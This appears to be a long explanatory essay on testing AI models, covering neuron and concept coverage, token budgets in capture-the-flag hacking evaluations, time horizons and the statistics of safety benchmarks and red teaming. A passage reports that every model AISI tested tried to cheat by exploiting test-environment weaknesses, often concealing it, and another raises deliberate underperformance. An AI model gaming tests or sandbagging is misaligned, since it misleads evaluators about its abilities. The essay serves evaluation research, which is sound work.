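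Coverage figures range from 1.7% to 96.6% for the same model and the same kind of tests, so "this suite covers 90% of the model" means little without the measure and the threshold. Coverage is also hard to compare between models. At a threshold of 0.5, ordinary texts covered 60.3% of Llama-2 and 99.9% of BERT, a smaller and older model from Google, but that doesn't mean BERT was tested more thoroughly.

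A measure that counted combinations of neurons would detect the missing red nose. But a layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Ren and colleagues left out the measures based on larger combinations and paths because the computation required grows exponentially.

Finer division has another problem. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that inputs designed to fool a network lie throughout the finely divided space, while natural inputs occupy very little of it. With coarse measures, coverage is almost complete after a few tests, but with fine ones it stays close to zero. A test that reaches a new region then raises the fine measure, but it is not obviously any closer to finding a fault.

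### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the most direct test of neuron coverage as a goal. They used eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. They took two standard methods for altering an image slightly so that a network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. By varying the strength of this term and other settings they generated 2,095 test suites, with over 200,000 images in all. They then checked whether suites with higher coverage were better in three respects, with 64 results for each:

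- For finding faults, meaning images that fooled the network, 2 results showed a strong positive correlation with coverage and 33 a negative one.
- For how natural the images looked, 1 was strongly positive and 44 were negative.
- For how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible answers, 3 were strongly positive and 21 were negative.

Raising coverage usually failed to find more faults or more varied ones, and often made the tests worse. This may be partly due to the study's method, which adds a term that pulls all the neurons in a layer towards the average activation. There is no reason to expect ordinary images to do this. The study is therefore better evidence about coverage as a target than about coverage as a description of tests collected for other reasons. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests,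 but they do not call it useless.

The 2019 paper suggests that the earlier tools found faults because they searched for inputs that fool the network, and that high coverage contributed little. DeepXplore's design fits this explanation, though the 2019 paper calls its own exploration preliminary.

### Same neurons, different answers

Programmers write a branch because they think two kinds of input need different treatment, so it is reasonable to guess that inputs on the same side of the branch are of the same kind. This guess can be wrong even in ordinary code. In the loyalty-points program, for example, the faulty line gives a wrong result for only some orders.

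Training adjusts all the weights in a network together, without anyone deciding what each neuron is for, and one neuron can contribute to many unrelated behaviours. Inputs that activate the same neurons can therefore produce different answers. Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, and answers "safe" if A's activation is higher than B's and "unsafe" otherwise. One input gives A 0.9 and B 0.8, so the network answers "safe". Another gives A 0.8 and B 0.9, so it answers "unsafe". If a neuron counts as covered when its activation exceeds 0.75, each input covers both neurons, and testing the second adds nothing to coverage even though its answer is different.

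Ren and colleagues found something similar in real models. When a model had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it. The researchers built large sets of harmless edits and of edits that caused errors, and measured how much each set added to the coverage of the original texts. On average, the edits that caused errors added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than the harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap was larger for models of Llama-2's type, with 4.1 points added by the edits that caused errors and 1.9 by the harmless ones. Still, most of the increase came from adding new texts of any kind.

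This limits how useful the bound from Walkinshaw and colleagues is for a network. Their formula works for anything that a test either covers or doesn't, including neurons. For one of the image networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested, which has 532,490 neurons, the formula gives at most about 5.9 million random tests. A tester who ran them could say with 90% confidence that fewer than one input in ten would activate a neuron that no test had activated. But the tester would learn very little from this about how often the network fails, because an input can get a wrong answer even if it activates only neurons that the tests had already activated.

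### Coverage of topics and concepts

For large language models, some researchers now count subjects instead of neurons. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how well a set of harmful requests tests a model's refusals. The requests include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content despite its training to refuse.

They first gave each model 100 harmful prompts covering the categories of interest and recorded the activity in its middle layers. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 64 directions along which this activity varied most. They treat each direction as a safety concept, which a new prompt activates if it moves the model's activity far enough in that direction. The simplest of their six measures is the share of concepts that at least one prompt activates. Others count pairs of concepts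 that occur together, or clusters of similar prompts.

Wei and colleagues compared these measures with five neuron-level ones on three open models, using two collections of harmful prompts. Plain neuron coverage stood at 99% or 100% before they added anything. They then added either harmless prompts or successful jailbreaks to each suite. These are the average changes:

| Prompts added | Neuron measures, first collection | Neuron measures, second collection | Concept measures, first collection | Concept measures, second collection |
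|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | +21.6% | +43.3% | +0.8% | +2.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +9.6% | +12.9% | +7.7% | +17.9% |

Adding requests that could not test the model's refusals raised the neuron measures more than twice as much as adding attacks that worked. The concept measures rank the two correctly, and they also respond to variety. When Wei and colleagues kept a suite at 100 prompts but drew them from ten categories of harm instead of two, the concept measures rose by 52% and the neuron measures by 1%.

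The testers didn't have to change the models, but they did have to choose the concepts, and that choice largely determines the score. When Wei and colleagues built the concepts from two categories of harm and then measured suites about other categories, scores fell by about 25%. The method should work this way, but it means that high coverage applies only to the dangers somebody thought to include. A danger missing from the first 100 prompts may have no direction of its own.

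Testers without access to the weights can still count topics, phrasings or types of attack. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) recommends systematic coverage of both the wording and the meaning of inputs. Testers can reuse a suite built this way on another model, unlike a list of covered neurons, but they can't reuse the results, because Dobslaw and colleagues treat any change of model, settings or prompt template as a new system to test. Topic coverage also depends on a form of the assumption about paths, since it only helps if the model treats prompts on the same topic similarly, but in Ren and colleagues' example a single misspelt word reversed an answer.

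### Coverage as a guide to the search

Defenders of coverage can accept most of this and reply that coverage is still useful for choosing the next test. Ordinary fuzzers use it this way. When an input follows a new path through the program, the fuzzer tries variations of that input. The method doesn't assume that the path contains a fault. *RobOT* (2021) describes two tools, DeepHunter and ADAPT, that use neuron coverage in the same way.

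Some evidence supports the reply. Ren and colleagues found that coverage reflects variety fairly well. In 44 of 56 comparisons, coverage was higher for a set of real texts than for sets made of slight variations on a few of them. With BERT at a threshold of 0.75, 2,500 texts from one category covered 59.0% of neurons. Adding another 2,500 from that category raised this to 67.5%, while adding 2,500 from a second category instead raised it to 83.0%.

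They also tested whether coverage helps find texts that change the model's answer. Starting from 1,000 texts, they generated 10,000 variations by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Random variation produced 1,589 texts that changed the answer. Keeping and further varying the texts that raised neuron coverage produced 1,604, a difference that could easily be chance. Using boundary coverage instead produced 1,815, and a combination of three measures produced 2,045, or 29% more than random variation.

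That is a real gain per text, but it may overstate the value of coverage. The guided search keeps editing texts it has already edited, and a text with several edits is more likely to get a different answer regardless of its coverage. Measuring coverage also takes time. The combined search took about 265 seconds on classification tasks and more than two hours on translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues don't report how long random variation took, so a tester can't tell whether using the same time to test more random texts would have found as many errors.

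When coverage is used to select tests, the choice of measure matters more than whether coverage is used at all. Wei and colleagues mixed harmful prompts that were useful for testing with an equal number of rephrased duplicates and harmless requests, then selected half of the pool by how much each batch added to coverage. Random selection would find about half of the useful prompts. On the first collection, selecting by their combined concept measure found 70% of them, while selecting by the neuron measures found 25%, because duplicates and harmless requests kept activating new neurons.

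## Hacking tests with larger token budgets

Testers of an AI agent have to decide not only which inputs to cover, but also how long to let the agent work on each one before they stop it and record a failure. Capability claims depend heavily on this time limit, because a model that fails in ten minutes may succeed if given ten hours.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Developers often claim in safety cases that a model cannot do something. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists "the model lacks dangerous capabilities" among the usual arguments in safety cases for advanced AI.

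The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the effect of longer attempts mainly in hacking tests. Many of these are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text (the flag). Success is easy to check, and the check is almost perfectly reliable, because the model either submits the right text or doesn't. If a model fails, the main doubt is whether the testers gave it enough resources.

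### Late successes

Testers usually cap the tokens, time, money or turns (steps in which the agent acts and sees the result) an agent may use on each attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, these caps used to make little difference. Older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly didn't help.

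AISI and Irregular, a security company, checked whether this was still true. Each tested models released through November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a suite of 71 tasks, that would be about six, and a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded all six as beyond the models' abilities.

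The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore gains about as much as going from one million to two million, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens.

Even so, an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. The limit counts the tokens an agent reads as well as those it writes, and an agent rereads its own history at each step.

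AISI could not tell how much of the gain in this study came from the models and how much from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its attempts. It also ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

### Seven benchmarks and a success curve

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues extended the work beyond hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also reused AISI's data for ten models on the suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and for five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Each model made five independent attempts at each hacking task. On the five main benchmarks, each model made five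 independent attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions.

They used three simple methods to help the models do well:

- *Larger budgets.* Each attempt could use 5 million to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, and up to 100 million on the hacking ones.
- *Context compaction.* A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier part.
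- *Repeated submissions.* The model could submit up to 999 answers. Under one feedback condition it learned whether each answer was right, and under the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. An attempt ended early if the model kept submitting equivalent answers.

An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model never identified which one. This is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but less so for medicine, where ten diagnoses are of little use to a patient if only one is correct.

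To show how success depends on the budget, McFadyen and colleagues draw a curve. Let sᵢ be the final score of attempt i, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The attempt's score at a budget of t tokens is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve for a benchmark is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all attempts. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, succeeds after 2 million, 8 million and 30 million tokens, and fails twice. Its success rate is 20% at a budget of 5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million, and all three figures are correct.

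If the curve is still rising where testing stops, a larger budget would probably have produced more successes. McFadyen and colleagues measure the growth at the limit as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the success rate in percentage points and "cap" is the largest budget tested. The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model succeeds 55% of the time at 25 million tokens and 58% at 50 million, g is 3/0.301, or about 10.

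Growth counts as weak in this study if g is below 1, but very few late successes are enough to push it above that threshold. The hacking suite has 355 attempts per model, so each success is worth 0.28 points, and two in the second half of the budget push g above 1. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had only 12 problems in this study, so a single late success is enough. All ten models were still above the threshold on the hacking suite at 50 million tokens. This shows that some attempts failed at the cap that would have succeeded with more tokens, but not that this happened often.

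### Where more tokens help

The gain from larger token budgets varied widely across the five main benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues collected the budgets used in other published tests, converted them to tokens where necessary, and measured how much the success rate rose above those budgets. The gains below are averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain beyond the usual budget |
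|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

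The two large gains varied widely between models, with a spread of 10 or 11 points either side of the average. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't.

Another AISI publication, *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), reports a larger software gain, with performance on the two software benchmarks improving by about 25% when the budget rose from one million to 10 million tokens. The results differ because the papers measure from different starting points. Where usual budgets cover a range, McFadyen and colleagues count only the gain beyond its upper end, which is 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement happens below those budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro, doubling a budget of 16 million tokens should add almost nothing, but performance is still rising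 steeply at the strictest published limit, equal to about half a million tokens.

Readers often can't tell which of these situations applies. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token budget and 47 gave no time limit.

A flat curve also needs careful interpretation, because a larger budget can't help an agent that has stopped trying anything new. On HealthBench, virtually every attempt ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, so it never came close to using its 10 million tokens. The same was true of more than 90% of the failed attempts on SWE-Bench Pro.

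Dividing a token budget among several attempts sometimes gives better results than using it all on one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved was 42% with one attempt and 61% with ten. On HealthBench, the share of conversations with a good enough answer rose from 50% to 78%, although giving a single attempt more tokens had not raised it.

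The HealthBench result is less reliable, because the oracle was another model acting as judge, and it overrated 17% of answers by a wide margin and underrated 18%. The best of ten scores is more likely to be one that the judge overrated, which weakens McFadyen and colleagues' argument that such errors cancel out. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so most of that gain is probably real.

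McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most when a task lets the model search, revise and check its own work. Hacking fits this description well, since a failed break-in usually gives immediate feedback and carries little penalty.

### Time horizons

Success rates on different suites are hard to compare, so many testers convert them into a time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

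METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task, now usually six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50%. In the usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time L is

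1 / (1 + (L/H)^β),

where H is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%, so it is always shorter. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person. On tasks of about two hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

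AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for hacking when it may use 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the best models' 80% horizon with this budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

In July, AISI recalculated the horizons with larger budgets. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the strongest models from about 2 hours to about 14. The fitted trend over the previous year also became about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9.

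The direction of this result is much more certain than the 14-hour figure. AISI's longest hacking task takes a human expert about 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the tasks tested. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. In May, AISI had written that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon.

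Lyptus Research, a separate group, found a similar effect. When it raised the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the 50% hacking horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Horizons have other weaknesses that more tokens don't fix. METR (2026) puts the usual margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

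AISI knows that its 2.5-million-token limit makes models look weaker than they are. It keeps the limit so that horizons stay measurable and comparable over time. Researchers compared programs in a similar way, by running the same test generator on each. A fixed limit works for ranking models under the same conditions, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model cannot do something.

### Tokens and the length of a task

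A fixed budget affects long tasks most. AISI took 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and found the cheapest successful attempt at each. The tokens needed rose with human time according to a power law,

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0.

If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this line.

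AISI illustrates the law with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These examples don't fit the exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. With that exponent, an hour-long task should need 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but going from thousands to millions suggests a factor of about 1,000. The first two examples can be reconciled if "thousands" means tens of thousands. But going from an hour to a 40-hour week should multiply the tokens by only 13 to 40, far less than the factor of 1,000 between millions and billions.

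The Last Ones is a better reference point. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Scaling from that point, the fitted law implies roughly 1.5 million to 4 million tokens for an hour-long task and 50 million to 60 million for a week's work. But AISI also mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would take an engineer weeks. Either that model used far more than the minimum or the law fails for very long tasks.

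*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons why more tokens can help. A long task needs more reading and writing even from someone who makes no mistakes, so an agent with too few tokens may run out partway through a task it could have finished. But an agent may also use extra tokens to try many wrong approaches until one works, and the returns to this kind of search can be poor. Redwood gives the example of needing eight times the computing to double the horizon. In AISI's hacking estimates, 20 times the tokens gave seven times the horizon, and at that rate eight times the tokens would give nearly four times the horizon. This suggests that the low cap often interrupted work that was going well.

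### What a success and a failure prove

A model that breaks into a system once has shown that it can, and testing with a larger budget won't change that conclusion. If it fails, the testers know only that it failed with the budget, scaffold and number of attempts they used.

When a model gets the flag, someone has to check how it did so before counting the result as evidence of the intended skill. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, for example by exploiting a weakness in the test environment instead of doing the task as intended. The models often didn't mention this in their written reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

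McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of its five attempts succeeded. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it may understate the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly and may need to succeed only once.

Failures are weak evidence even about the budget that the testers used. By the calculation behind the rule of three, five failures at a task give 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than 45% of the time. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would still fail all five 59% of the time. The calculation assumes that the model was trying, and if it underperformed on purpose, the failures would be even weaker evidence.

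*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) gives a notation for everything that a success rate depends on:

A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B).

M is the model and π is the procedure it follows, such as making one long attempt or several short ones. D is the mix of tasks, I is the information available to the model, E is the environment, H is the scaffold and B is the budget. Only M belongs to the model, so the paper treats a measured rate as an estimate for one configuration, not as a property of the model.

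Attackers choose their own token budgets, so people who test a model's hacking ability cannot assume the budget will stay the same, whereas engineers who test flight software can usually assume that the aircraft will carry the same computer, with the same memory and time to respond. Someone who wants to break into a bank may be willing to spend far more than $60 on an attempt. The price of tokens also falls over time, as AISI points out, so an attack that is too expensive today may become affordable without any change to the model. The claim that a model cannot carry out an attack can therefore be a fair summary of the tests but false for a customer with more money.

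### The cost of testing 71 tasks

At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, testing one model on 71 tasks with five attempts each costs

71 × 5 × $10 = $3,550.

Each attempt cost less than $60, so the total would be below $21,300. Either sum is small for a government institute or an AI company, so cost is a weak reason to stop at 10 million tokens.

Stronger claims cost much more to support. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a model succeeds on fewer than 1% of attempts at a task takes 300 attempts that all fail. Doing this for all 71 tasks would cost about $213,000 at $10 per attempt, and probably more, since failed attempts tend to use more of their budget than successful ones. The result would still apply only to a budget of 50 million tokens.

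Raising the limit to 500 million tokens mainly makes failed attempts more expensive. If a fifth of the 355 attempts still fail, and each uses its whole budget at ten times the old maximum price, those 71 failures alone could cost nearly $43,000. The whole suite would then cost at least 12 times the original $3,550, for a little over three more doublings of the budget.

These sums cover only tokens, which are one part of the cost of an outside assessment. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but restarts, repairs to broken tasks and checks for cheating usually extend the work to at least one or two weeks.

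Testers can reduce the number of attempts they run. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool, optstop, that keeps a running estimate of the success rate and stops testing when the estimate is precise enough or no longer changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. The reduction would be smaller for a suite with only five attempts per task. Stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, because one rare success may be what testers are looking for, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It doesn't reduce the number of tokens each attempt needs.

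### Choosing a budget

Irregular suggests looking at cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a tester runs 100 attempts at each of three budgets:

| Budget (tokens) | Average cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1 | 2 | $50 |
| 10 million | $4 | 20 | $20 |
| 50 million | $15 | 30 | $50 |

These numbers are invented, but in March AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on their harder tasks. As the token budget grows, the cost per success first falls, because the extra tokens turn failures into successes. It then rises as more of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

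The lowest point shows roughly what an attacker would have to pay, which helps in judging how attractive an attack is. But testing only up to that budget is not enough to support a claim that the model can't carry out the attack. In the example, a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would miss ten successes, and an attacker with a valuable target might be willing to pay $50 for one of them.

For claims that a model cannot do something, AISI is working on what it calls a minimum informative budget, which is found by raising the token budget until the model stops solving new tasks. A failure beyond that point is more likely to reflect the model than the test. This would be the counterpart of a test-quality measure for programs, since it would show whether a test could have detected the ability in question.

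Testers would have to recheck the minimum informative budget for each new model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. Testers who set the limit using the older models would have underestimated the newer ones. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

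How many tokens are enough would also depend on the kind of task. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt on its software tasks and found that the benefit of more tokens was "modest beyond 5M tokens". In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher suspected that 8 million tokens had been too few for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and repeated the test with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed. But on AISI's hacking suite, Opus 4.5 was one of the ten models still improving at 50 million tokens. The scaffolds differed as well as the tasks, and the threshold for "still improving" was low, but testers can't assume that a budget large enough for software is large enough for hacking.

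METR's evidence doesn't establish a general limit for software. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that performance levels off in every period it examines, but where it levels off depends on how the testers use the tokens. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr and a co-author, both at METR, recall expecting results on a set of machine learning research tasks to level off quickly. Single attempts did tend to level off, but taking the best of more and more attempts kept improving the score. They write that nobody at METR yet knows where the limits are.

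They suggest that testers let an AI work until its performance stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would. An expert charging $100 an hour would cost $1,200 for the longest task in AISI's hacking suite, which is 20 times the maximum possible cost of any of AISI's 50-million-token attempts.

Testers would need far fewer large runs if they could predict the results from smaller token budgets, and AISI is developing methods for this. The simplest is to extend the curve of success rate against token budget. If a model succeeds on 40% of attempts at 2.5 million tokens and 50% at 10 million, each doubling adds five points, so the forecast for 50 million is about 62%. This is safer than extrapolating a flight program's failure rate down to one in a billion hours, because the forecast reaches only a little beyond the data and testers can check it with a few runs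 at the larger budget.

But the curves may understate the success rate at small budgets, and so overstate the gain from extra tokens. Testers usually draw them from long attempts, counting each one as a failure until it succeeds. An agent told it has only 2.5 million tokens may work differently from one told it has 50 million, perhaps by submitting its best guess before its tokens run out.

A forecast of the average is also little help in predicting the result on any one task. If a model has never solved a task, there is no curve to extend, and the best guide is how long the task takes a person. If we scale down from The Last Ones, a 12-hour hacking task should need around 20 million tokens, with a wide margin of error. A failure at 2.5 million tokens is therefore almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability, while repeated failures at 50 million are at least some evidence.

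## Safety benchmarks and rare harmful answers

A larger token budget helps testers find out what a model can do, but it helps much less in testing a claim about its tendencies, such as "the model almost never gives a harmful answer". Refusing a request takes few tokens, so testers mainly need many requests, and often many answers to each.

Developers commonly support safety claims with a benchmark, a fixed set of harmful prompts that a model should refuse. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the value of that result depends on the rarity of the harmful answers the developer wants to rule out.

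### 520 prompts and no harmful answer

If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, the chance that it gives none to 520 independent prompts is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%, so it passes more often than it fails. Kaur (2026) calls such a pass a "false certification" in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

The clean result also barely distinguishes this model from one that is twice as safe. A model with one harmful answer in 2,000 prompts passes 77.1% of the time, compared with 59.4% for this one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.77, where 1 would mean the result was no evidence at all. An observer who had thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to 44%.

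The same calculation gives very different answers at other rates. In this table, the last two columns compare each rate with half that rate.

| Harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts come out clean | Factor by which a clean result shifts the odds | Prompts needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
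| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

To shift the odds by a factor F between a harm rate p and a lower rate rp, testers need about

n = ln F / (p(1 − r))

clean prompts. Kaur derives F from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start out even, F should be 100. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

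For a given budget of test prompts, there is a largest factor by which one result can shift the odds, which Kaur calls the evidential ceiling. Rescoring or regrouping the results afterwards cannot raise it. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for dangers that rare and look for other kinds of evidence.

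But Kaur defends benchmarks as well as criticising them. A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100, and by the rule of three it puts the rate below about 1 in 174. Kaur also finds that at a rate of 1 in 100 a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer, but this is partly an artefact of the comparison. A model with that rate should give about five harmful answers to the 520 prompts, so a single one also favours the safer hypothesis, only less strongly than none.

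### Eight benchmark suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight widely used suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. By the rule of three, seven of them are large enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the harm rate is 1 in 100, but none is large enough when the rate is 1 in 1,000.

Comparing the harm rates of two models is harder than putting an upper limit on the rate of one. If a new version cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the improvement. For an 80% chance, testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model.

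Kaur took only the size of each of the eight suites and assumed the harm rates, so the audit is mostly arithmetic. One suite, XSTest, measures how often models refuse harmless requests, and another, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test. The results therefore describe what a suite of a given size could show and don't rank the suites by quality.

Real benchmarks are probably weaker than their size suggests, because their authors write many prompts as variations on a few patterns. If prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, n prompts carry about as much information as

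n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 153.

Benchmark prompts are also unlike most of what users type. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user prompts and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. Most real users are not trying to cause harm, which makes the difference less important. The benchmarks may resemble the prompts of people who are, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

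### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

Skilled attackers can get much more evidence from each attempt than a fixed benchmark does. In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave and change their approach as they learn what works. Kaur's formula covers this too, if p becomes the chance that the whole procedure succeeds against an unsafe model and rp the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. Each failed attack then shifts the odds towards "safe" by

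(1 − chance against a safe model) / (1 − chance against an unsafe model).

Kaur's figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Procedure | Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | Failed attempts | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompt | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 1.3 |
| Attack that separates the models well | 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| Attack that separates the models well | 90% | 10% | 5 | 59,049 |
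| Attack that separates them badly | 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |

The two kinds of attack succeed equally often against unsafe models, yet one failure of the first is stronger evidence that a model is safe than five failures of the second. An attack that works 90% of the time on every model, safe or unsafe, would provide no such evidence when it fails. Red teams usually report only how often their attacks succeed, which is not enough to determine how much evidence a failure provides.

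Repeating a test five times is also more work than it sounds, because each attempt must start again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of the earlier ones. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt. To estimate how often an attempt succeeds against unsafe models, testers need a reference model that they know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. The success rate against safe models is even harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a model is safe.

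Kaur argues from this that a harm rate is not a property of the model. The rate testers observe depends on the model, how they try to draw out harm, how they score answers, what kind of attacker they assume, and how they sample. Changing any of the last four changes the rate without changing the model.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most benchmarks collect one or a few answers per prompt, but a model that chooses tokens at random can refuse a request many times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models. They first had each model answer each request once, choosing the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 random answers to each request.

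| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

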